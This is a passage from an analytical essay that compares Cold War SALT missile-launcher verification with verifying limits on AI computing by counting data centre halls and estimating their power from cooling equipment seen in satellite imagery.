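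Accounts differ on when the delay ended. The State Department reported that the Soviets had met their new target of 1 June 1976. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that they did not finish until October.

An episode from 1975 gives some idea of how accurate the count was. American intelligence expected the Soviets to report 6 submarine tubes above the threshold of 740, but they reported 23. McCrory said that the analysts had noted one more submarine that might have gone on sea trials, and that they later confirmed the Soviet figure. The American error was small, at 17 tubes (about one submarine, or 2 per cent of the threshold), but it was the Soviet report that revealed it.

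The Soviets asked about 177 old American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles. The United States had retired these launchers but had not demolished them to the standard it now required of Moscow. The government had sold some of them, and Senator Frank Church said that one in Idaho held pesticides. Graybeal thought the Soviets raised the matter mainly to balance the American complaints. They could check these launchers by satellite, read the county records, or drive out and look, which Americans could not do in the Soviet Union.

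### How SALT II patched the rule

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It kept the launcher as the basic unit and added rules for most of the gaps. Article IV(5) dealt with spare missiles at the silos. Each side undertook:

- not to supply launch areas with more intercontinental missiles than normal deployment, maintenance, training and replacement required
- not to store missiles at launch sites beyond normal deployment requirements, or provide facilities for doing so
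- not to develop, test or deploy systems for the rapid reload of launchers

In 1972, only a silo's size limited it to one missile at a time, and nothing prevented a crew from reloading it after firing. Article IV(5) made one missile per launcher a rule that applied both before and after firing, and an agreed statement defined "normal deployment requirements" as one missile at each launcher.

Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who debated Kupperman, was confident that satellites would spot forbidden reload equipment. This was reasonable, because missiles of this size need large vehicles and handling gear, and the treaty article concerned known places that satellites already watched. But the article gave no number for the missiles that maintenance and training might need, and it did not cover missiles stored elsewhere. Article VI did apply the treaty's overall limits to arms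 in storage, but for silos and submarines the "arms" were the launchers, so a missile in a distant warehouse did not count.

For MIRVs, the negotiators based the count on flight tests rather than on what each silo held. If either side had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever was inside. Each side could have at most 820 such launchers for land-based missiles. No existing type of land-based missile could carry more warheads than the most it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. Bennett explains that American radar could follow the roughly two dozen test flights of a new Soviet missile, and that an aiming and release manoeuvre counted as a warhead even if the missile released nothing.

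This finally limited the number of warheads per missile, though the limit was high. The Soviet Union could have filled its 820 places with 308 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s carrying six, for a total of 6,152. Each side could also introduce one new light missile with up to ten warheads, which would raise the maximum to 8,200. Compliance could not always be observed, either. The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven warheads and promised never to deploy it with more than three, but Soviet satellites could not see inside the nose cone to check.

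SALT II replaced the vague 10 to 15 per cent limit on increases in silo size with a firm 32 per cent limit on increases in volume, which is the increase produced by widening a silo by 15 per cent. This ruled out the looser reading of the 1972 limit, which allowed volume to grow by about half.

The treaty also finally defined a heavy missile as one that exceeded the heaviest existing light missile in launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them). The heaviest light missile was the SS-19, so the missile that had caused the dispute became the upper limit for light missiles. The two sides still did not agree on its weight. The Americans announced the figures they would use for their own new missile, and the Soviets said nothing, which Glenn thought repeated the mistake of SALT I.

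SALT II only partly restricted mobile missiles. The Soviets agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. A temporary protocol, printed in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, barred both sides from deploying mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. Once it expired, such launchers would count towards the totals unless the parties agreed otherwise. Another clause limited launchers under construction to what a normal building schedule required. This partly addressed the old worry that the Soviets might build extra submarines under cover and launch them all at once.

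The Senate never approved SALT II. President Carter asked it to delay the debate in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and each government then said it would observe the terms as long as the other did, according to the Aerospace Corporation. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records that President Reagan ended the arrangement in May 1986 and accused the Soviets of violations.

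### Whether adequate verification was enough

The ratification debate of 1979 was largely about whether verification was "adequate". Nobody claimed that the United States could see every violation. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman who supported the treaty, argued in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (*Scientific American*, 1979) that American surveillance was ample to detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, had withheld his support after the United States lost its listening posts in Iran, which had monitored Soviet missile tests. After intelligence briefings, he testified that no violation large enough to affect the strategic balance could escape detection (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The SALT II Treaty*, 1979).

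Milburn and Watman (1979), in *SALT II: Verification*, a paper from Ohio State University, tried to make the standard precise. Verification is adequate, they wrote, if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. They then estimated that chance for a secret new weapon. The Soviets would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, all four would escape notice with a probability of:

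0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

A major weapon took at least ten years to go through these stages, so the warning would probably come early. Milburn and Watman thought the real chance of detection at each stage was much higher than half.

The multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, but they may not be. A government that has found a way to fool the satellites during testing may be able to use it again during production. In the extreme case, where hiding one stage means hiding them all, the chance of escaping detection is 50 per cent. A secret stock of an existing missile would also need no new development or testing, so the government would have to hide only production and deployment. Under the original assumptions, its chance of success would be 25 per cent. On the other hand, Graybeal argued that secrecy causes delays, raises costs and makes the weapon less reliable, because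 the government cannot test it properly.

The critics' main complaint was about what the treaty allowed. Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the two sides were negotiating about the wrong things, since "launchers don't kill" and warheads do. Kupperman wrote that being fully verifiable does not make a bad agreement good. Even if Aspin and Toon were entirely right about detection, that would not answer this complaint. In open hearings, American officials described the warheads added under SALT I, but these were legal, so the United States had no violation to report.

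Perry, who supported SALT II, largely accepted the point about SALT I. He told the Senate that SALT I had started a process and limited missile defences, but had essentially failed to reduce offensive weapons. He expected both sides to keep adding warheads under SALT II. He also thought the Soviets would reject any proposal that stopped them from modernising their land-based missiles, as they had rejected Carter's attempt to halt the growth in March 1977. If he was right, the Soviets would not have agreed to tighter limits on warheads in 1979, even if the United States could have verified them.

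## Finding and counting server halls

Missile silos have a distinctive shape, but server halls are large, flat-roofed buildings that look like warehouses. Analysts who count halls from orbit therefore identify them mainly by the equipment around them. This works well for very large sites whose rough location is already known, but much less well for small sites or when analysts have to search a whole country.

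### What marks a building as a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or along the outside walls, where it appears from above as rectangular units with fans on top. The backup generators, usually diesel, appear as rows of narrower rectangles without fans beside the hall. The substation takes power from the grid and lowers its voltage. In the United States it is usually an open grey lot with metal frames and transformers, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building.

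According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building as large as a server hall is probably a warehouse if it has only trucks and loading areas around it. The surroundings matter because server halls look plain. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, has about 200,000 GPUs, yet the Federation thinks its main building might be hard to identify without the infrastructure next to it.

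These signs can mislead. A substation beside a hall may serve another customer. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although Epoch AI says that one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch's staff still found some of these data centres. After the *New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched pictures of Madison County, noticed a large area of cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

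How much an analyst can see depends on resolution, meaning the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation and Epoch AI give these rough requirements:

| What the analyst looks for | Resolution needed |
|---|---|
| Cleared land, building outlines, new roofs | 10 metres |
| Substations, rows of generators, cooling towers with large fans | 50 centimetres |
| Small fans on air-cooled chillers | 30 centimetres or finer |

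Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply frequent, free pictures at 10-metre resolution, which is good enough for a huge campus. But a hall with 10 megawatts of equipment can fit on about 2,000 square metres, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That area covers only 20 pixels at 10-metre resolution, compared with 8,000 at 50 centimetres. A recent sharp picture costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

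Sharper pictures do not show what kind of computing goes on inside a server hall. Satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centres from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A limit on AI chips would therefore need another way to exclude halls that process bank records or store people's photographs. Epoch AI uses company statements and estimates of who owns which chips to supply what the pictures lack. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. The Federation accepts that the chips are not visible from orbit, but thinks the pictures are good enough to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

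### From cleared land to a finished roof

Server halls are easiest to track during construction. Builders clear the site, mark out the halls, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and cladding. The foundations can show where the rows of racks will stand, and an analyst can still check this in archived pictures after the roof covers them. Cooling equipment and substations come late, shortly before the owner starts the computers. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a few cloudy weeks will rarely hide the whole process.

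Buildings at one site may be at different stages of construction. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* reports three buildings that appeared complete, a fourth that was an unfinished shell with 17 cooling units already on its roof, and a fifth that was only an outline in the ground. Pictures can sometimes also show that a hall is running. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* judges one building to be in operation from coloured streaks on its cooling fans. The streaks appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and a turning blade moves in between.

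The Federation compared pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with company announcements. The builder, Khazna, announced the project on 15 October 2024. It planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, and said that work had begun and that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A Sentinel-2 satellite picture taken the day before the announcement supports the claim that work had begun. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a road.

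On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced in a press release that the steel structures were complete. A picture from 3 April, 18 days earlier, shows unfinished foundations and bare earth in the eastern part of the site. That picture alone does not disprove the claim, but pictures from 28 May and 10 June show builders still covering the foundation layer, apparently with concrete, and the steel frame was only nearing completion on 22 August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April, the company had also changed its schedule and expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026.

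The case shows that a builder's claims about a known site can be checked by satellite, but finding the site is harder. On 3 May 2024, more than five months before the announcement, pictures showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units at Ajman, but nothing that indicated a data centre was coming. The pictures were also a check only on Khazna's construction milestones, not on its figure of 100 megawatts.

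### How complete the best public census is

Epoch AI maintains the most complete public list of AI data centres. At its launch in November 2025, the list covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 per cent of the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. It now has 96 sites. Epoch AI estimated the list's coverage at 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

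For every 100 H100-equivalents on the list, the central estimate implies another 117 at unlisted sites. The top of the interval implies 27 and the bottom implies 233.

By comparison, the American count of Soviet submarine tubes in 1975 was wrong by about 2 per cent of the threshold. But the CIA was trying to find every launcher, with the best satellites of its day. Epoch AI works mostly from public sources, prioritises the largest sites, and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency could presumably find many sites that Epoch has not listed.

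A treaty count might also lose some of Epoch's advantages. Epoch usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases before turning to satellite pictures. Building permits supply many of the details. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where permits are often public, but a government that wanted to exceed a ceiling could stop publishing them. The Federation considers ordinary satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, even very large ones, because the buildings may look too generic.

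Epoch calculated its coverage by comparing the computing power at its listed sites with an estimate of all the AI chips sold. It could not have done this from satellite pictures alone, because there is no way to tell from the pictures how many halls were missed. Anyone who wants to know how complete a count of halls is therefore needs separate information about the chips, which weakens the idea that counting halls could replace counting chips.

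Smuggling makes that separate information harder to use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the country's AI computing. Some of these chips may be in halls that analysts already know about, but the chips' owners have good reason not to disclose them.

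### How small a hall can be and still stand out

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, how detection changes as a facility shrinks depends mostly on cooling. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its owner will probably use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual.

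A facility a tenth of that size would more likely use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

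An unusual building may not be a data centre. If 3 per cent of the 100,000 small commercial buildings in a hypothetical region had cooling towers, that would be 3,000 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten partly address this problem by noting that a data centre's towers stand on the ground in tall arrays and look different from the small units on some commercial roofs. But this does not help identify Amazon's standard halls, which an analyst would have to recognise by features other than cooling.

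Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test for the figure of 10,000, of a classifier that Joshua Clymer (2025) made to pick out data centres. They report that it found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster. Buskirk (2016) had earlier trained classifiers for the same task in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, a thesis at South Dakota State University.

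This is weak evidence for a boundary at 10 megawatts. The largest facility the program missed had 3.2 megawatts, and the sample had no facilities between that size and 10 megawatts, so the results would fit a boundary at 4 megawatts just as well. The economics of cooling towers give some independent reason to expect a change somewhere between 5 and 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large facilities the sample contained. If there were only ten, a program that misses a quarter of such sites would still find all ten about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.06). They also do not report a false-alarm rate. In the invented region, a program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 is based on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or more determined researchers might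 find smaller facilities.

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents also depends on when the chips were made. The amount of cooling equipment depends on how much heat a hall produces, so a hall of about 10 megawatts stands out whatever chips are inside. With as much computing per megawatt as OpenAI's Abilene campus, that hall would hold about 12,400 H100-equivalents. If chips keep becoming more efficient, more computing will fit into a hall too small to stand out.

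### How sure outsiders can be when an owner hides a hall

All of this assumes an owner who makes no effort at concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten are much less confident about owners who do, and they say that the subject needs more research. Their judgements come to roughly this:

| Computing power of the facility | If nobody is hiding it | If the owner is hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | Outsiders can find it | Hiding it is difficult, but outsiders cannot rule it out |
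| 10,000 | Outsiders can usually find it | Outsiders cannot rule it out, and satellites alone are unlikely to be enough |
| 1,000 | Hard to distinguish from other commercial buildings | Outsiders can have little confidence |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive outside | Outsiders can have little confidence |

They also suggest an upper limit on the size of any hidden facility. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. No secret cluster could then contain more than about that many.

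That is not very reassuring, because a million chips is enough for one of the largest AI data centres. The limit also assumes that chips with a known owner are not in a hidden hall. This may be wrong in a treaty between governments, since a well-known company could install chips at an undeclared site with its government's help.

The chance of discovery depends on the number of hidden halls as well as their size. A government hiding a million H100-equivalents in halls of 10,000 each would need 100 halls. If each hall independently had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of all 100 escaping notice would be about three in 100,000. But a method that hides one hall may hide the rest equally well, in which case the extra halls add little risk. Whether so many separate halls could work together on one AI model depends on their network links.

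Satellite images are more useful when someone can follow up on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that satellite or aerial pictures could help identify hidden data centres, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Aircraft can take sharper pictures and view buildings from the side, but they need permission to enter the airspace. Electricity records might also reveal an unusual building, if the local utility shares them. Inspections, flights and electricity records all require cooperation, which counting halls was meant to avoid.

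### What counts as one site

The SALT negotiators could count silos one by one because each was a separate hole with a lid, but data centres have no such natural unit. Epoch AI defines a data centre as a building or group of buildings that run AI hardware, stand close together (usually less than 10 kilometres apart), and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings need not share a network, and a single building and a large campus each count as one data centre.

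This works for a database but would cause problems in a treaty. The planned Abilene campus has eight server buildings, so it could count as one site or as eight buildings. At Ajman, Khazna plans 20 "halls" under what appears from above to be one main roof, and an outsider could not confirm the number once the roof was on. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio is even harder to count. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's description of it as a mixture of weatherproof tents, Meta's own buildings and colocation facilities, where companies rent space for their computers.

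Ownership also affects the count. Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park as Meta's Prometheus. Its definition treats these as three sites because three companies run them, but would treat them as one if a single operator ran all the buildings. Under a rule based on that definition, a government could lower its total by transferring buildings to a single operator, without changing the number of chips.

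The boundary of a campus is easier to draw, because builders usually clear the land first and the edge of the clearing shows up well in pictures. But most of the land inside it has no server halls on it. According to Epoch AI, the Abilene campus covers about 3.5 square kilometres and its eight server buildings cover 0.36, or about 10 per cent. At Colossus, the main building covers 0.07 of 0.39 square kilometres, or 18 per cent. The area of a campus is therefore a poor guide even to the size of its buildings.

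A treaty limit on any unit, such as sites or buildings, would encourage owners to make each one larger, much as the SALT I limit on submarines encouraged boats with more missile tubes.

### A count of halls under the four tests

Most large halls are visible enough to count, at least when analysts know where to look and nobody is hiding anything, but most halls below about 10 megawatts are not. Missing the small halls would matter little for a ceiling of many millions of H100-equivalents if they held few chips. But Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 megawatts, many of which its list leaves out, could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The gap would make a rule about small clusters unworkable. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about 600 times smaller than the facilities that Koopmanschap and Barten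 think satellites can reliably find.

Chips can run outside purpose-built halls as long as they have power and cooling. Meta uses tents for part of Prometheus, and the Federation notes that smaller data centres can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings. A count of large new halls would miss chips in converted buildings and containers. Developers need large halls only to the extent that they need very many chips in one place.

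One advantage of counting halls is that new ones are slow to build. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. A rival would therefore have months of warning before a new campus of that size could run. The warning would be much shorter if the halls already existed. A government could build data centres for ordinary computing, which satellites cannot distinguish from AI data centres, and install AI chips in them later. Those halls might lack the power or cooling for the newest chips, and adding either could be visible. Even so, a treaty that exempted ordinary data centres would leave governments with halls they could use for breakout.

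A simple count fails most clearly on the fourth test, whether each unit can hold only a bounded amount. Abilene has 824 megawatts of IT power in 0.36 square kilometres of server buildings, or about 2.3 kilowatts per square metre. Khazna's plan for Ajman works out at about 1 kilowatt per square metre of footprint, and Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt hall at 5. These figures do not all measure area in the same way, but they suggest that one building can support several times as much equipment as another of the same size.

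The differences between whole sites are much larger. Epoch AI lists 20,000 H100-equivalents for Lake Mariner and 1.1 million for Colossus 2, xAI's larger campus in Memphis. Under a limit of 100 sites, a country could have 2 million H100-equivalents if its sites resembled Lake Mariner and about 110 million if they resembled Colossus 2.

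## Reading capacity from cooling equipment

A data centre's heat output is a better guide to its capacity than the number or size of its buildings. Almost all the electricity it uses becomes heat, which the owner has to release outdoors, usually with equipment that a satellite can photograph. Analysts can therefore estimate megawatts by counting fans, though they can be badly wrong if they mistake one kind of equipment for another.

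### Why the electricity leaves as heat

Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer* notes that nearly every watt IT equipment uses ends up as heat that must be removed. Electrical resistance turns the energy into heat as a chip's transistors switch on and off, and almost none of it is stored, turned into movement or carried away in the signals that leave the chip. A hall whose computers draw 50 megawatts must therefore shed about 50 megawatts of heat, plus a little more from its power supplies and lights.

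AI chips produce this heat in a small space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in ordinary data centres commonly use about 10 kilowatts, and large fans and air conditioners can remove that much heat. Air cannot absorb heat fast enough to cool an NVL72, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the hall. The equipment for the last stage has to be outdoors because it releases too much hot air or water vapour to vent through the side of the building.

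Analysts want to know a data center's power, but they often have little direct information about it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that this is why the group concentrates on cooling.

### What the equipment looks like from above

Most large sites use one of three kinds of outdoor equipment.

| Equipment | How it sheds heat | What a sharp satellite picture shows |
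|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | A refrigeration circuit takes heat from the water, and fans blow outside air over its hot coils | Long boxes in neat rows, each with many small fans (24 apiece at Abilene) |
| Cooling tower | Warm water meets outside air, and some of it evaporates | Rectangular blocks in clusters, each with a few very large fans |
| Dry cooler | Hot water runs through finned pipes, and fans blow outside air over them without evaporating any water | Banks of fans, sometimes as large as those on a tower |

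A cooling tower often works with a water-cooled chiller, a refrigeration machine that usually stands indoors, so satellite images show only the tower. Some sites, such as Colossus, have both towers and air-cooled chillers, a combination the Federation of American Scientists considers unusual.

Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers are fairly easy to tell apart by the size of their fans. Towers and dry coolers are harder to tell apart, and the difference matters more, because a tower cools by evaporating water and can therefore remove much more heat per fan than a dry cooler can.

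### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of several hundred products. For air-cooled chillers, it fitted a curve that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the number of fans on it. Cooling towers have a separate model. Across the different types, the useful measurements are the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space that the whole unit takes up. Once analysts have identified the type of equipment and counted the units, they calculate:

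IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so dividing by the cooling overhead leaves the computers' share. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity. It is usually a little higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

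Suppose a site has 40 chillers that can each remove 2.5 megawatts of heat, or 100 megawatts in all. Dividing that total by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of about 91 megawatts, and multiplying the result by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives a facility power of about 109 megawatts.

A real case comes from one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. It has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and each fan is 5.5 metres across. From this, Epoch AI estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which allows a check. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

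144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent. But the permit lists water flow rather than heat. The convention assumes that the towers cool the water by about 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius), and if they cooled it by 15 degrees Fahrenheit, the same flow would carry away 50 per cent more heat. The match therefore confirms that the model can reproduce the towers' nominal rating from a picture, but doesn't establish how much heat the building produces.

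That second question matters at Omaha. *Google Omaha*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's directory, attributes only 79 megawatts of IT power to each of the three operating buildings. At a peak PUE of 1.2, such a building would use about 95 megawatts in total, and seven towers could remove more than twice that much heat. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for more powerful computers. If 79 megawatts is right, an analyst with only the picture and the formula would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of more than two.

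### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. The main reason is that a unit removes more heat when its fans turn faster. Analysts can count the fans but, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, they cannot determine how fast the fans are turning.

Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity and found its estimates nearly perfect. In others it compared the model's estimates with a different reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, and they were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. Epoch AI also thinks any one estimate of IT power has about an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts.

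The range of 77 to 118 per cent probably overstates the model's accuracy on new sites, because the group tuned the model partly on the same reference data. Before the tuning, the largest error was higher. Individual estimates can also be very broad. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reports a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts from the group's calculations, compared with a published expected capacity of 300.

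For a treaty, the national total would matter more than any one site. Suppose a country has 25 sites of equal size, each with the same chance of error. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the estimated total would be within about 7 per cent of the truth four times in five. But if owners generally run their fans faster than the model assumes, every estimate is too low, and adding up more sites doesn't correct the error.

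### Buildings that the model gets wrong

The largest error Epoch AI describes was at Fairwater, Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin. Epoch's analysts mistook the fans there for cooling towers, and their cooling-tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which, like dry coolers, do not evaporate water.

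Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that hot water flows to cooling fins on each side of the building, where 172 fans cool it. Each fan is 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 megawatts of IT power for the site, about a quarter of the mistaken figure. The listed power works out to roughly 2 megawatts per fan. The fans at Omaha are slightly smaller, but each corresponds to 15 megawatts of cooling capacity and between 5 and 6 megawatts of listed IT power.

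The group noticed this mistake because the answer was so high. A smaller mistake of the same kind might have gone into the database.

Fairwater's capacity has remained difficult to estimate from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put each planned building at around a gigawatt but warned that this was more speculative than the group's other estimates. The current directory entry lists satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings among its sources, but not the cooling model. The campus also uses more than one cooling method. Drone pictures published by the research firm SynMax show that in August 2026 the large cooling array served one hall, while the hall beside it had units along its sides.

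Some of the heat at such a site doesn't come from AI chips. Glenn Lockwood's notes on Fairwater describe a separate, air-cooled building that contains storage and millions of ordinary processor cores. Its cooling belongs in an estimate of the site's IT power, but including it in an estimate of AI capacity would make that estimate too high.

Amazon's standard buildings cause the opposite problem because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's model doesn't cover their cooling system, so it gives no estimate for them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack. That is likely for companies trying to get the most out of their chips, but a government trying to hide its chips might accept less power per rack. At 10 kilowatts per rack, 50 megawatts of equipment would fill 5,000 racks instead of the 500 needed at 100 kilowatts. The hall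 would have to be much larger, but it might not need such conspicuous cooling.

### What moving fans reveal

Cooling equipment can also show roughly when a building starts work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, where builders began clearing three zones in October 2023. Two of the zones later had enough cooling to suggest AI computing and the other did not, so cooling can sometimes help to separate AI halls from ordinary ones. The group then used pictures of the towers to judge which buildings were running:

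| Date | Evidence | IT power counted at the campus |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 is complete, with coloured streaks on some fans | 42 MW |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour above some of Building 1's towers; Building 4 has towers but no vapour, and a crane stands over it | 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | Streaks on some of Building 4's fans, and cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| 18 August 2026 | Streaks on some of Building 5's fans | 170 MW |

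The streaks show that the blades were turning, as at CoreWeave's site in Chester. Counting Building 4 as soon as its towers appeared would have added 45 megawatts at least two months too early.

Moving fans are good evidence that something inside needs cooling, but they don't show how much. At Horinger, the group counted a building's full estimated capacity after seeing streaks on some of its fans. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* records streaks on a few fans at a site in Alabama but counts its capacity as zero, because builders appeared to be finishing the neighbouring building. Both decisions may be right, since crews test fans before a hall opens, but they depend on an analyst's judgement. A missing plume of vapour is weaker evidence than a still fan, because vapour shows up best in cold, damp air and a busy tower may have no visible plume in summer.

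An owner might also be able to hide how much of the cooling equipment is running, although hiding the equipment itself would be much harder. Satellites pass at predictable times, and the owner could stop some of the fans during each pass if the water in the pipes can absorb the heat for a few minutes.

### Doubts about what imagery can measure

Heim and Pilz's doubts about counting and identifying chips from satellite images still apply, because a fan on a cooling tower looks the same whether the heat comes from new chips, old chips or a hall full of storage equipment.

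The Federation of American Scientists answers Heim and Pilz's doubts about power with the Colossus estimate, but this is a weak rebuttal because the top of the estimated range is two and a half times the bottom. The errors that Epoch AI reports for other sites make a better case. But all these figures estimate capacity, and Heim and Pilz were writing about consumption. The Federation itself treats the cooling figures as approximations of capacity, not as measurements of the energy a site uses.

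Whether capacity or actual use matters depends on the rule. A ceiling on infrastructure would limit capacity, so it could be verified without knowing how much the computers were used. But photographs of cooling fans would be little help in verifying a limit on the size of a training run, which depends on how much computing took place.

### Spare, stronger and hidden cooling

Owners install spare cooling in case a unit breaks, so an estimate based on the number of units will be too high. Overestimating is the safer error for a rival, but the owner can use the spare cooling to add chips later without changing anything outside. At Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by a reported rack occupancy of about 76 per cent. If the existing cooling can serve every rack, filling the empty ones would increase the number of chips by nearly a third (1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.32).

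A change of cooling method can make an estimate too low. For example, evaporative assistance uses a little evaporating water to help an otherwise dry system. According to *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026), this commonly lowers a site's peak hourly PUE by about 10 to 30 per cent, leaving more of its power supply for the computers.

Take an invented site with 130 megawatts of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.3, which leaves 100 megawatts for IT equipment. A 10 per cent reduction would bring its PUE down to 1.17:

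130 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 111 megawatts of IT power

A 30 per cent reduction is impossible at this site because it would take the ratio below 1. Better cooling can also free up only a limited amount of power. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* gives a rule of thumb that cooling takes 60 to 80 per cent of the electricity that does not go to IT equipment. Here that would be 18 to 24 megawatts, so even cooling that used no electricity would increase the power available for IT equipment by less than a quarter.

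The gain is limited because the power supply stays the same. Changing the cooling method would matter far more if a treaty limited the number of fans but not the power supply. An owner could then replace dry coolers with cooling towers and remove several times as much heat with the same number of fans, as the figures for Fairwater and Omaha suggest. This resembles the problem with MIRVs, but it is easier to see because replacing a bank of dry coolers takes outdoor construction and towers need a steady supply of water. A treaty could set a separate limit for each type of equipment, but the two sides would then have to agree on which type they were looking at.

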